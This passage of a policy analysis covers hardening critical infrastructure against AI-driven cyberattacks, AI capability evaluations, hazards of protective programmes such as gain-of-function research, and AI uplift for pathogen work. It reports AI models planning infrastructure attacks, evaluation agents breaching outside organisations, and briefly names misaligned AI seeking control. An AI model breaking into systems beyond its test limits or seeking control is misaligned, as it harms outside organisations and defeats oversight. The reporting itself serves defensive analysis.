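The European Union has gone much further with its Cyber Resilience Act, which has been in force since December 2024 and covers most hardware and software sold there. Makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026. From December 2027 they must sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and generally provide security updates for at least five years, or face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of global revenue. The Act does not require a particular language, but it makes memory errors more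 expensive for the companies that ship them. It largely exempts volunteers who give software away, so a company that builds a volunteer's library into a product is responsible for the library's flaws. The company may find it cheaper to help pay for rewriting the library in a memory-safe language.

A separate EU directive on product liability treats software as a product from December 2026. People can claim compensation from the software's maker if a defect, including a security flaw, injures them, damages their property or destroys their personal data. Businesses cannot claim under the directive, so a hospital or factory that loses money in a ransomware attack must rely on its contract with the supplier, which often limits what the supplier must pay.

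## Can critical services be hardened before AI-driven attacks outpace them?

Power plants, waterworks, hospitals and local governments depend on old software and machinery that they can't replace quickly, so safer programming languages will take many years to reach them. In the meantime, they can make their systems harder to break into and prepare to keep working when their computers fail. Criminals, hostile states and accidents have already caused billions of dollars of damage without AI, so these measures can have a large benefit even if AI-driven attacks never materialize. The benefit varies a lot between services, though, and water services have had only small losses so far.

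### Why old equipment stays exposed

Water and power plants use programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that open valves and start pumps. Thirty years ago, someone had to be in the building to change how a plant dosed its chemicals. Many utilities have since put their controllers online so that staff and suppliers can check them remotely. In November 2023, hackers affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard took over a controller at a pumping station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Hammer writes in *The Password Was Still the Factory Default* that the device was open to the internet and still had its factory password, reportedly 1111. American agencies later counted at least 75 compromised controllers of the same make, including at least 34 at water systems.

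Patching is slow because operators can't restart a turbine or a pump whenever the manufacturer releases a fix. They have to wait for a planned shutdown, and engineers need to test the fix first because a faulty one could stop the machinery. Hospitals often can't change the software on scanners and other medical devices without the manufacturer. Some old equipment no longer gets fixes.

Small operators are also short of technical staff. Small water utilities typically have one to three technical employees, who also do other jobs, according to MeriTalk's *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026). In May 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported that over 70% of the water systems it had inspected since the previous September violated basic security requirements. Some had never changed default passwords, and others still let former employees log in.

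Larger companies may not know what they need to protect. Individual factories and warehouses often choose their own control equipment, so some companies can't say how many devices they own, according to Head Topics' *爆増するサイバー攻撃、魔の手はITだけでなく「OT」にも 元米軍のセキュリティ専門家が警鐘*, a Japanese report on a November 2026 press briefing.

### How the basic measures work

An inventory lists every device, the software on it and what it connects to. Without one, staff can't tell which machines need a fix or which are open to the internet. Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password isn't enough to get in.

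Network segmentation puts barriers between parts of a network, so somebody who breaks into the office email can't reach the pumps. In 2020, ransomware (malicious software that encrypts files until the victim pays) spread from the office network of an American gas company to the screens its operators used to watch the equipment. It didn't affect the controllers, but the company shut the facility down for about two days. A stronger barrier might have kept the ransomware in the office network.

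Offline backups are copies that an intruder on the network can't reach. In 2017, the NotPetya malware wiped the servers that recorded who could use the shipping company Maersk's network. Maersk had about 150 of these servers, each holding a copy of the same records, but all but one were online and failed together. The remaining server was in Ghana, where a power cut had happened to disconnect it, and staff used its data to rebuild the network.

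Manual operation lets a service continue in a reduced form. At Aliquippa, staff disconnected the controller and ran the station by hand. This requires working switches and people who remember how to use them, and plants can check for both by running drills. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) warns that operators could lose this option if they redesign their systems around AI, and recommends keeping older or manual modes available even though maintaining them alongside the automated system costs money.

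### What incidents without AI have cost

The loss figures in the table come from a joint American and Canadian inquiry, a White House estimate and the two companies concerned.

| Incident | Cause | Reported loss | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American blackout, 2003 | Power lines touching trees, while a software fault silenced the alarms | $4–10 billion in the United States | Backup alarms, drills |
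| NotPetya, 2017 | Russian military malware, spread through Ukrainian tax software | About $10 billion worldwide | Segmentation, offline backups |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Criminals with a stolen password | $4.4 million ransom, partly recovered | Multi-factor login, segmentation |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Criminals with a stolen login | About $3.1 billion in 2024 | Multi-factor login, backups |

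These figures are not comparable, and most are too low. Colonial's pipeline carried nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast, and the ransom leaves out the cost of shutting it for most of a week. The $3.1 billion is the cost to UnitedHealth, which owns Change Healthcare. It leaves out the losses of hospitals and pharmacies that went unpaid for weeks because Change handled their insurance claims. Neither the blackout nor the 2024 CrowdStrike outage involved an attacker, so spare capacity and manual procedures are valuable against mistakes as well as attacks.

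Some of the measures cost very little compared with such losses. The criminals got into Change through a server without multi-factor login. If multi-factor login cost $100 a year for each of UnitedHealth's roughly 400,000 employees, the company would spend $40 million a year, which would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of a $3.1 billion loss by 1.3 percentage points. Protecting the one server would have cost almost nothing, but somebody first had to notice that it was unprotected, which is why an inventory matters.

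### Do the measures reduce losses?

Insurance data suggest that basic security measures reduce incidents, but it is hard to say by how much. In 2023 the broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' answers to security questionnaires with their claims. Clients that had hardened their systems, for example by switching off features they didn't need, were between five and six times less likely to have had an incident. Those with multi-factor login were only about 1.4 times less likely. Microsoft researchers estimated a much larger effect that year, with multi-factor login cutting the risk of an account takeover by about 99%. Both results could be right, because an intruder who can't take over an account may use a software flaw instead, and a company can report using multi-factor login while leaving one server unprotected.

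The comparison between clients also has a selection problem, because companies that buy security measures tend to be more careful in other ways. Suppose careful companies have half as many incidents as careless ones, whatever they buy. If 90% of the companies with a measure are careful, compared with 30% of those without it, the first group will have 35% fewer incidents even if the measure does nothing. That would explain the whole effect of multi-factor login in the Marsh data. A selection effect of that size couldn't explain a five-fold difference, so the evidence for hardening is stronger. Insurance claims are also a poor guide to attacks by states, which many policies exclude.

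Past losses from cyberattacks on water systems can justify only the cheaper protections. In January 2024, hackers made a storage tank in Muleshoe, Texas, overflow for about 30 to 45 minutes, and Hammer reports that no cyberattack has ever delivered contaminated water to an American tap. Paying an outside company $20,000 a year to protect each of the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States would cost $1 billion a year. If a day without water costs $100 per person, that spending would break even if it spared a million people a ten-day outage every year, and hackers have never caused anything close to that.

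Changing default passwords and taking controllers off the open internet might cost $2,000 per system, or $100 million in total. Preventing one ten-day outage for 100,000 people would cover that cost. The larger programme might still be worthwhile without AI if war with a capable state is likely enough. American agencies reported in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had been inside some infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently to be able to disrupt services in a crisis.

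### What attackers gain from AI

American officials have already linked AI to attacks on infrastructure. In August 2026, five agencies warned that hackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, against Siemens controllers, according to WaterISAC's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026). The cybersecurity agency CISA said hackers had targeted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems in at least 12 states that July, but that none of the attacks caused significant disruption (SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026)).

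Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, adds that some towns told residents to boil their water as a precaution after hackers changed the pressure. Iran-backed hackers also reportedly forced a British power plant to close for four days, without affecting the wider supply. The experts Sabin interviewed said AI had reduced the time and skill hackers need to understand specialised equipment, which once required studying technical manuals or buying the device. They said it had not changed how hackers get in.

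Differences between sites used to give infrastructure some protection. Robert Lee, who runs the security company Dragos, said at the Japanese briefing that until about 2021 substations in Washington and Tokyo used different equipment and communication methods. An attacker who wanted to cause physical damage had to design a separate attack for each site. AI could make that preparation much less work.

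AI-driven attacks don't always succeed. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that in January 2026, hackers used Anthropic's AI model Claude to explore the network of a Mexican water utility. Claude found a login page that led towards the control systems and needed only a password, but the hackers failed to get through. The 90% in the title comes from tests by the security company Frenos, in which the leading models planned attacks on simulated water and power systems. Some of those plans left out essential steps or assumed access the attacker didn't have.

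### The 32-step test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has publicly tested whether AI can carry out a long cyberattack by itself. Taking over AISI's simulated company network requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance, and AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The later Mythos version was also the first model to complete a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts (Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*).

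With only ten attempts, 6 successes are compatible with a true success rate from 26% to 88%, so the improvement from 3 to 6 could be luck. AISI also cautions that its results don't show how the models would perform against companies that are actively defending themselves.

Simple arithmetic suggests that even imperfect defences would help. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a 60% chance of finishing would mean a 98.4% chance of success at each step. Defences that lowered the chance at each step to 95% would reduce the chance of a complete takeover to 19%, and lowering it to 90% would reduce the chance of takeover to about 3%. Attackers can retry a failed step or look for another route, so the actual benefit would be smaller.

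Forecasts of how quickly these abilities will grow have soon become outdated. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted (AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). The research firm Lyptus separately estimated 5.7 months (The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). Over three years, about as long as a large utility might take to rebuild its network, the tasks would become 23 times as long if the length doubled every 8 months and 200 times as long if it doubled every 4.7 months. No utility can plan around a range that wide, so utilities have reason to prefer measures that work regardless of the attacker's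 skill, such as disconnecting a controller that doesn't need to be online.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

AI companies have tried to give defenders a head start. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview so they could search their own software for flaws. Anthropic later added about 150 more organisations, including some in power, water and health care (Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*). OpenAI's Daybreak offers approved defenders AI models that look for flaws, then write and test fixes. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) also describes a project that pays security researchers to check AI-generated reports before they reach volunteer maintainers of open-source software.

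By May 2026, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they considered serious, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Fixing them has been much slower. The table covers only the flaws Anthropic itself reported to open-source projects. Its May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and its November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

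| Date in 2026 | Reported | Known to be patched | Share patched | Not known to be patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 6% | 1,499 |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the backlog tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers fixed about 23. At that rate of fixing, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported no more. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

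The backlog is probably less dangerous than its size suggests. Outside experts had not checked 3,225 of the reports, so some may be false alarms, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Anthropic's dashboard claimed 421 fixes, but Garrity found only 202 in its detailed ledger. The security expert Bruce Schneier raises similar doubts about the May figures in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objecting that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details.

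OpenAI's numbers look much better. By June, human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 of its security tool's findings as fixed, and software had marked over 500,000. These are OpenAI's own counts, and a finding may be much less serious than a confirmed vulnerability. The tool's users were also often fixing their own code, which is quicker than asking a volunteer to do it.

### Who benefits from the head start

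The case that AI favours defenders is strongest for companies that control their own software. They can search the code before releasing it, and every flaw they fix is gone for all attackers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, and most users get Firefox updates automatically. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on the safety of artificial general intelligence similarly proposes, in its section on societal readiness, using AI to patch infrastructure before attackers can use AI against it.

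A waterworks gains much less, because a fix is useful only once somebody installs it. Suppose attackers take 30 days to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack. A company that installs fixes within 14 days is safe, but if AI cuts the 30 days to three, the company is exposed for up to 11 days. A plant that installs fixes only during a yearly shutdown waits six months on average, so faster attacks raise its exposure from about 150 days to about 180. The bigger change for the plant is that many more people may now have the skill to attack it.

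Operators who can't patch must rely on measures that don't depend on patching, such as segmentation, multi-factor login and manual operation. Anthropic gives similar advice. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support, with priority for water, power, local government and other services short of money. OpenAI aims for the subsidised access to be used within six months. Much of the $1 billion is access to OpenAI's own products, so the cost to the company may be well below that figure. A utility with two technical employees may not have time to act on what the models find, so hands-on help seems more useful to it. Texas has started a programme that includes free assessments and repairs, and *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer et al., 2026) calls for direct help to small utilities nationally.

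### Resilience as national strategy

Jackson argues that countries should treat resilience as a source of economic advantage as well as safety. He expects AI accidents and misuse to become routine, so the country that benefits most from AI may be the one that loses least to them. In his illustration, a country that gets advanced AI late but has 5% lower losses eventually overtakes the leader.

The result depends heavily on the size of the losses. Suppose AI brings each country $100 billion a year, and accidents and attacks cost the leader $98 billion of that, leaving it $2 billion. A follower with 5% lower losses nets $6.9 billion a year and would make up a five-year delay in about two years. If the leader lost only $50 billion a year, catching up would take the follower a century. Jackson's argument is therefore persuasive only if AI's costs nearly cancel out its benefits. He sets aside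 outright catastrophes, so the paper doesn't estimate the most extreme AI-specific losses.

His point about weak links applies even if the harm from AI is modest. A company gains less from protecting itself when an attack can reach it through a careless supplier or utility, so each may wait for the others to spend first. Regulation can get them all to spend, but the EPA withdrew its attempt to require basic cybersecurity at water utilities after states and industry groups challenged it in court.

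Electric utilities have done better. The United States requires them to protect their control systems, and Lee says that they recovered the cost through customers' bills and that standards rose across the country. If water utilities billed their customers in the same way, the $1 billion programme would cost the average American household about $8 a year. In a town of 500 households, each would pay $40 to cover the town's $20,000 share, unless larger utilities or the government helped.

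## When does a resilience investment create a new hazard?

Some protective measures can cause the kind of disaster they are meant to prevent. A vaccine laboratory may let a virus escape, and a faulty update to security software can crash the computers the software protects. The expected cost of such hazards, H in the formula for net value, is hard to estimate because it often depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss.

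### Accidents and insiders

The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, may have come from inside the American biodefence programme. In 2010 the Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, had carried out the attacks alone. Ivins had died in 2008, so no court tested the case. The FBI had linked the spores to a flask at his laboratory, but the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the genetic evidence did not prove the link, because some of the shared mutations could have arisen independently. The review panel did not judge whether Ivins was guilty. According to the Associated Press (2011), it considered the science consistent with the FBI's conclusion but weaker than investigators had claimed.

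If the Justice Department was right, a programme to protect Americans from anthrax gave the attacker his material and his skills. The attack also led governments to build more laboratories for dangerous pathogens. By 2010, 10,639 American workers had approved access to the most tightly controlled pathogens and toxins. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 3,515 laboratories worldwide at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, nearly half of them in the United States. Counts of level 4 laboratories range from 43 to 110, because nobody keeps a complete international register. King's College London's *Boom in labs handling dangerous pathogens not matched by biosafety and biosecurity* (2023) counted 69 operating, planned or under construction, up from 59 two years earlier, and found that three-quarters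 were in urban areas.

Most accidents in these laboratories harm few people. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* notes that American laboratories reported 639 releases between 2004 and 2010. Only 11 led to infections, and none of the infected workers died or passed the disease on. But 11 infections are too few to rule out even a 20% chance that the next one spreads. Many of the controlled pathogens, including anthrax, also rarely pass from person to person.

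Work on vaccines has caused accidents too. In 2007 a strain of foot-and-mouth virus used to make vaccines leaked from a damaged wastewater pipe in Britain and started an outbreak in livestock. In 2014 a Belgian vaccine plant released live poliovirus into the sewers. The largest recent accident was in Lanzhou, China, where expired disinfectant at a veterinary site let the bacterium *Brucella* escape into the air in 2019. Garbuglia and colleagues report that the city had counted 10,528 cases by November 2020. mRNA vaccine factories largely avoid this hazard because they work from a virus's genetic sequence rather than the live virus.

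### Making viruses more dangerous

A virus that escaped from a laboratory could start a pandemic if it spread easily between people, and some researchers alter viruses in ways that make such spread more likely. "Gain-of-function" research gives an organism a new ability or strengthens an existing one. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) explains that virologists use the term for a broad range of experiments, many low-risk. The dispute is about experiments that make a pathogen deadlier or more contagious. In the best-known case, two teams, one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets.

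Supporters argue that such work can show health agencies which mutations to look for in wild viruses, so that vaccine makers can start before a dangerous strain spreads among people. Drug developers also grow viruses exposed to a new drug to learn how resistance might arise. Critics reply that scientists could learn much of this from weakened viruses or isolated proteins.

The two sides disagree enormously about the risk. According to *Gain-of-Function Research*, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used data on past laboratory infections to estimate that a level 3 laboratory has a 0.01–0.1% chance per year of starting a pandemic that kills between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. Fouchier used the same data but allowed for his laboratory's extra precautions, and estimated one pandemic every 33 billion years.

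Fouchier's figure is too low as an overall estimate of the risk because it doesn't account for a possible error in his calculation. If there is one chance in a thousand that he overlooked something and the true risk is 0.01% a year, that alone makes the overall risk at least once in 10 million years. But Lipsitch and Inglesby's range can't apply to every level 3 laboratory. Across 3,515 of them, even 0.01% a year would mean a pandemic about every three years. The range is plausible only for the few laboratories that work with viruses capable of causing a pandemic.

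Other estimates are closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's. Lynn Klotz estimated that 14 laboratories working on bird flu modified to spread among mammals had a combined chance of about 2.5% of causing a pandemic over five years. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated a 0.002–0.1% yearly chance of a pandemic from accidents in American research on potential pandemic pathogens. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* doubles this to include deliberate misuse and multiplies it by four to include other countries, which gives 0.016–0.8% a year. At the top of that range, the research would add a yearly risk about a third as large as the 2–3% chance of another COVID-19 in Madhav and colleagues' simulations.

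### How a small accident risk cancels a large benefit

Suppose a laboratory costs $200 million a year and studies potential pandemic viruses so that vaccines arrive sooner. A natural pandemic has a 2% chance of starting each year and would cost $23.8 trillion, the estimated loss of output and future earnings from COVID-19. The expected loss is therefore $476 billion a year. If the laboratory's discoveries reduced that loss by 0.1%, they would save $476 million a year, a net gain of $276 million.

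This gain would disappear if the yearly chance of an accident starting an equally costly pandemic were only 0.0012%, or about once in 86,000 years. The table shows how much the laboratory would have to reduce losses from natural pandemics to cover both its budget and its accident risk.

| Source of accident estimate | Chance per laboratory per year | H per year | Reduction needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
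| Fouchier | Once in 33 billion years | About $700 | 0.04% |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, low | 0.01% | $2.4 billion | 0.5% |
| Klotz, average of 14 laboratories | 0.036% | $8.5 billion | 1.8% |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, high | 0.1% | $23.8 billion | 5.0% |

For comparison, Glennerster and colleagues expect their vaccine factories to avert about 6% of the losses from the next large pandemic. An exceptional laboratory might avert 0.5%, but a single laboratory would hardly ever avert 5%. Adding laboratories that study similar questions makes the problem worse, because 14 of them carry about 14 times the accident risk but probably don't produce proportionally more useful knowledge.

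Precautions can reduce H cheaply. In *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026) simulated a laboratory with 20 workers, one of whom had caught a virus similar to the original strain of COVID-19. Without routine tests, the chance of an outbreak of at least 50 infections was 42%. Testing every worker weekly and isolating those who tested positive reduced it to between 20% and 30%, depending on the quality of the tests and the speed of isolation. At $50 a test, this would cost about $52,000 a year. If the risk of a pandemic fell by the same proportion, even the smaller reduction would be worth about $690 million a year at Lipsitch and Inglesby's low estimate. High-containment laboratories do not routinely test healthy staff, partly because managers worry about cost, logistics and false alarms.

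### What the United States has stopped funding

Searching for unknown viruses in wildlife raises a similar problem. In October 2021 USAID, the American foreign aid agency, launched DEEP VZN, a $125 million programme to train people in 12 countries to collect and analyse animal viruses that might infect humans. Supporters hoped the results would help detect and prevent outbreaks. But a collector could become infected in the field or the laboratory, and a published list of the most dangerous viruses could help an attacker choose one.

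The BMJ reported that two White House biosecurity officials privately advised USAID in December 2021 to end DEEP VZN, and that by July 2023 the agency had decided to do so. It cited "the relative risks and impact of our programming". The programme had received about 10% of its promised funding and had not started field work, according to Fronteras Desk's *USAID virus monitoring program gets canceled*. The decision is also relevant to Bernstein and colleagues' plan to monitor viruses in animals, because any assessment of that plan should include the risk of collecting the viruses.

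In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) went further and barred federal funds for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The ban covers work on a biological agent that could have serious consequences for society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

- making the agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect
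- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

An independent board must review borderline projects, normally within 90 days. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its existing grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years. Jay Bhattacharya, who directs the National Institutes of Health, calls the policy the first explicit government-wide ban on such research (Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*).

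The American Society for Microbiology supports strict oversight but objects that the policy's definitions are too broad and the line between banned and borderline research is unclear. It expects the ban to leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks (ASM (2026)). The policy doesn't prohibit vaccine and drug development, but a routine test for drug resistance could produce one of the seven outcomes. Reviewers' judgment of the test's possible consequences would then determine whether it is legal to fund. If they rejected work on strains that can't spread between people, the country would lose useful research with a very small H.

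The ban also does not cover risky research done without federal money, though institutions that receive federal grants for other work must report such projects. Most purely computational work remains legal, even if it involves designing new biological agents. The policy takes effect in mid-November 2026, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026).

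### When everyone relies on the same protection

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to software that protects Windows computers from intruders. The update crashed 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*). The effects were far out of proportion to that share because many of the computers belonged to airlines, hospitals and government agencies, as TechTarget reported.

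The insurer Parametrix estimated losses of $5.4 billion for America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, and perhaps $15 billion worldwide (Semafor). Health care companies accounted for $1.94 billion of the American total, and insurance would cover only $1.5 billion to $3 billion of the worldwide losses (Neowin). By these rough figures, a mistake in a security product cost more than the NotPetya attack.

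Security software can still be a good investment. If an outage like this happens once in 20 years, its expected cost is $750 million a year, and the software may well prevent more than that in losses. The larger problem is that the failures happen all at once. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% yearly chance of losing their computers. If the failures are independent, about ten hospitals lose their computers each year and can send patients to their neighbours. If all 1,000 depend on one supplier, the average number of failures is the same, but about once a century every hospital fails together and none can take the others' patients.

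Releasing updates in stages reduces this hazard. The CrowdStrike outage cost about $1,800 per device. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of the devices and noticed the crashes, the loss might have been around $150 million. The company promised to stagger future updates.

Attackers can also use updates to reach many victims at once, as they did with SolarWinds. In March 2026, an attack on LiteLLM, a popular package that connects programs to AI models, began with Trivy, a widely used security scanner. People downloaded the compromised version of LiteLLM thousands of times (Corbet 2026, *The many failures leading to the LiteLLM compromise*). The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing 'TeamPCP' Supply-Chain Campaign* lists tools from a second security company among the affected products. Security tools are attractive targets because they often have access to passwords and other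 secrets.

Waiting a few days before installing an update gives other people time to notice a bad one, but leaves known flaws open for longer. A reasonable compromise is to install urgent security fixes immediately and delay everything else. Small utilities would probably be worse off without automatic updates, since many have nobody to install fixes by hand.

### Tools and tests that can turn into attacks

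A system that finds software flaws is useful to whoever controls it, which is why Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to some of the models in Glasswing and Daybreak. The hazard is greatest between finding a flaw and fixing it. Anthropic's growing backlog of reported flaws would be valuable to a thief.

Even tests of what AI can do have caused real intrusions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Meta and Google have also disclosed intrusions.

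These incidents belong in H for any programme that pays for such tests. They are not a good reason to stop testing, because a company that releases a model without testing it may expose far more people to the same abilities. The operators had assumed that the test environments were isolated, so the isolation should be verified independently before each test, and somebody who can stop the test should watch it.

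### Does protection make people careless?

Flood researchers worry that levees can make losses worse. When a levee prevents small floods, the land behind it looks safe, so more people live there when a large flood comes. The geographer Gilbert White described this problem in the 1940s, and it later became known as the levee effect. A 2020 study by Ferdous and colleagues of four areas along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh found that population density had grown more where flood protection was stronger, and that death rates in the 2017 flood were also higher there. Four areas are too few to rule out other explanations, such as differences in water depth.

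A levee raises expected losses only if it leads to a very large amount of extra development. If the levee cuts the yearly chance of a flood from 10% to 1%, the damage in each flood would have to grow more than tenfold. Some of the new development is also a benefit of the levee, so an appraisal has to include both the extra economic activity and the larger loss when the levee fails.

The evidence from personal protection is more reassuring. American seat-belt laws saved lives, and a 2003 study of them by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found no significant sign of the more dangerous driving that economists had once suggested seat belts would cause. A 2020 review in *The BMJ* by Eleni Mantzari and colleagues found little support for some officials' fear, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, that people in masks would neglect other precautions.

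False security therefore seems more likely to affect buildings, budgets and institutions than people's daily behaviour. A government with vaccine factories might cut its spending on early detection, or a hospital with air cleaners might stop isolating infectious patients. An AI company might release a riskier model because it expects other people's defences to limit the damage. These changes can take years to appear, so a short trial of an air cleaner or a mask would miss them.

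### Surveillance that outlasts the emergency

Systems for detecting outbreaks can give governments power over people who aren't ill. During the pandemic, Chinese cities used phone apps that displayed a coloured health code, and people with a red code could not travel freely. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou gave red codes to 1,317 bank customers, many of whom had planned to protest because they could not withdraw their savings. The authorities later punished five officials.

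Democracies have also found new uses for such data. Singapore's government said it would use its contact-tracing system only to trace infections, but admitted in January 2021 that police could obtain the records for criminal investigations. Parliament then limited police access to serious crimes. The loss is hard to measure in money, but people who distrust a system may avoid it, and it then detects fewer outbreaks.

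The privacy risk depends on what the system records. Wastewater from a whole city reveals little about any one person, but samples from a single building reveal more. Metagenomic sequencing also picks up human DNA, which laboratories can filter out and delete. A sensor that detects airborne viruses in a small office could show that one of a few people was ill, even if it recorded no names.

In Apple and Google's contact tracing system, phones exchanged random codes and checked for matches themselves, so there was no central list of who had met whom. Health officials learned less about where infections were spreading, but the police had no list of contacts to request.

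### Designs that keep the hazard small

Passive protection usually creates a small H because it does not give anyone a new capability. For example, nobody can use an air filter to spread an infection or break into a computer. A filter can fail if nobody changes it, and a few passive measures have side effects, such as the ozone from far-UVC lamps, but building managers can measure and limit those effects.

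Pathogen-agnostic measures such as masks and ventilation also avoid much of the risk from research, since nobody has to collect or enhance dangerous viruses to develop them. Developing vaccines usually requires more knowledge of the pathogen, but researchers can reduce the hazard by working with harmless fragments or weakened relatives when they can learn the same thing from them.

Reversibility matters most when the size of H is in dispute. A city can switch off a lamp that irritates people's eyes, and a legislature can give a surveillance law an expiry date and require old records to be deleted. Nobody can recall a virus that has started to spread or a genome that thousands of people have downloaded, so research that could lead to either needs a much larger expected benefit before it starts.

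Avoiding central points of failure can cost more and make coordination harder. Two suppliers are more expensive than one, and a contact-tracing system without central records provides less information. Hospitals can limit the expense by using one main security product and keeping a few essential computers on another, so that a bad update can't disable every computer.

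## Do these investments reach the dangers that only AI brings?

Engineers and health officials designed most of these measures for ordinary viruses, hackers and accidents. The share of an AI-caused loss that a measure would prevent, r, varies greatly from one danger to another. The hypothetical $10 billion programme with $7 billion in co-benefits broke even at a 1.5% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe, provided it averted 2% of the loss. If it averts 2% of the loss in a pandemic but nothing in other catastrophes, and pandemics account for a fifth of the expected loss from AI, its average r falls to 0.4% and its break-even probability rises to 7.5%.

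The table gives a rough view of four dangers.

| Danger | What could make it less likely | What could limit the loss | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen made with AI help | DNA screening | Masks, clean air, detection, vaccines | Potentially large |
| Cyberattack run by AI | Memory-safe code, patching, multi-factor login | Segmentation, offline backups, manual operation | Potentially large |
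| Misaligned AI that seeks control | Secure software, shutdown plans | Biological defences, manual operation | Disputed |
| Seizure of power, or gradual loss of control | Very little | Manual operation, to some extent | Small |

### How much AI helps someone make a pathogen

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more people can do with AI than without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a physical laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the models' usual safety filters. For eight weeks, participants worked without instruction in the methods on tasks that modelled how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence, using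 a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The trial could easily have missed a benefit of AI to novices. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and a statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because text is a poor way to learn work done by hand.

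Some of the failures were due to bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and AI conversations for a DNA assembly task. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials for it, only 29 used the right pieces and method, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. If all 60 had received correct advice and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, because people who recognized the right pieces may also have been better at lab work. But models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes in that advice, so the trial is weak evidence about what a novice could do now.

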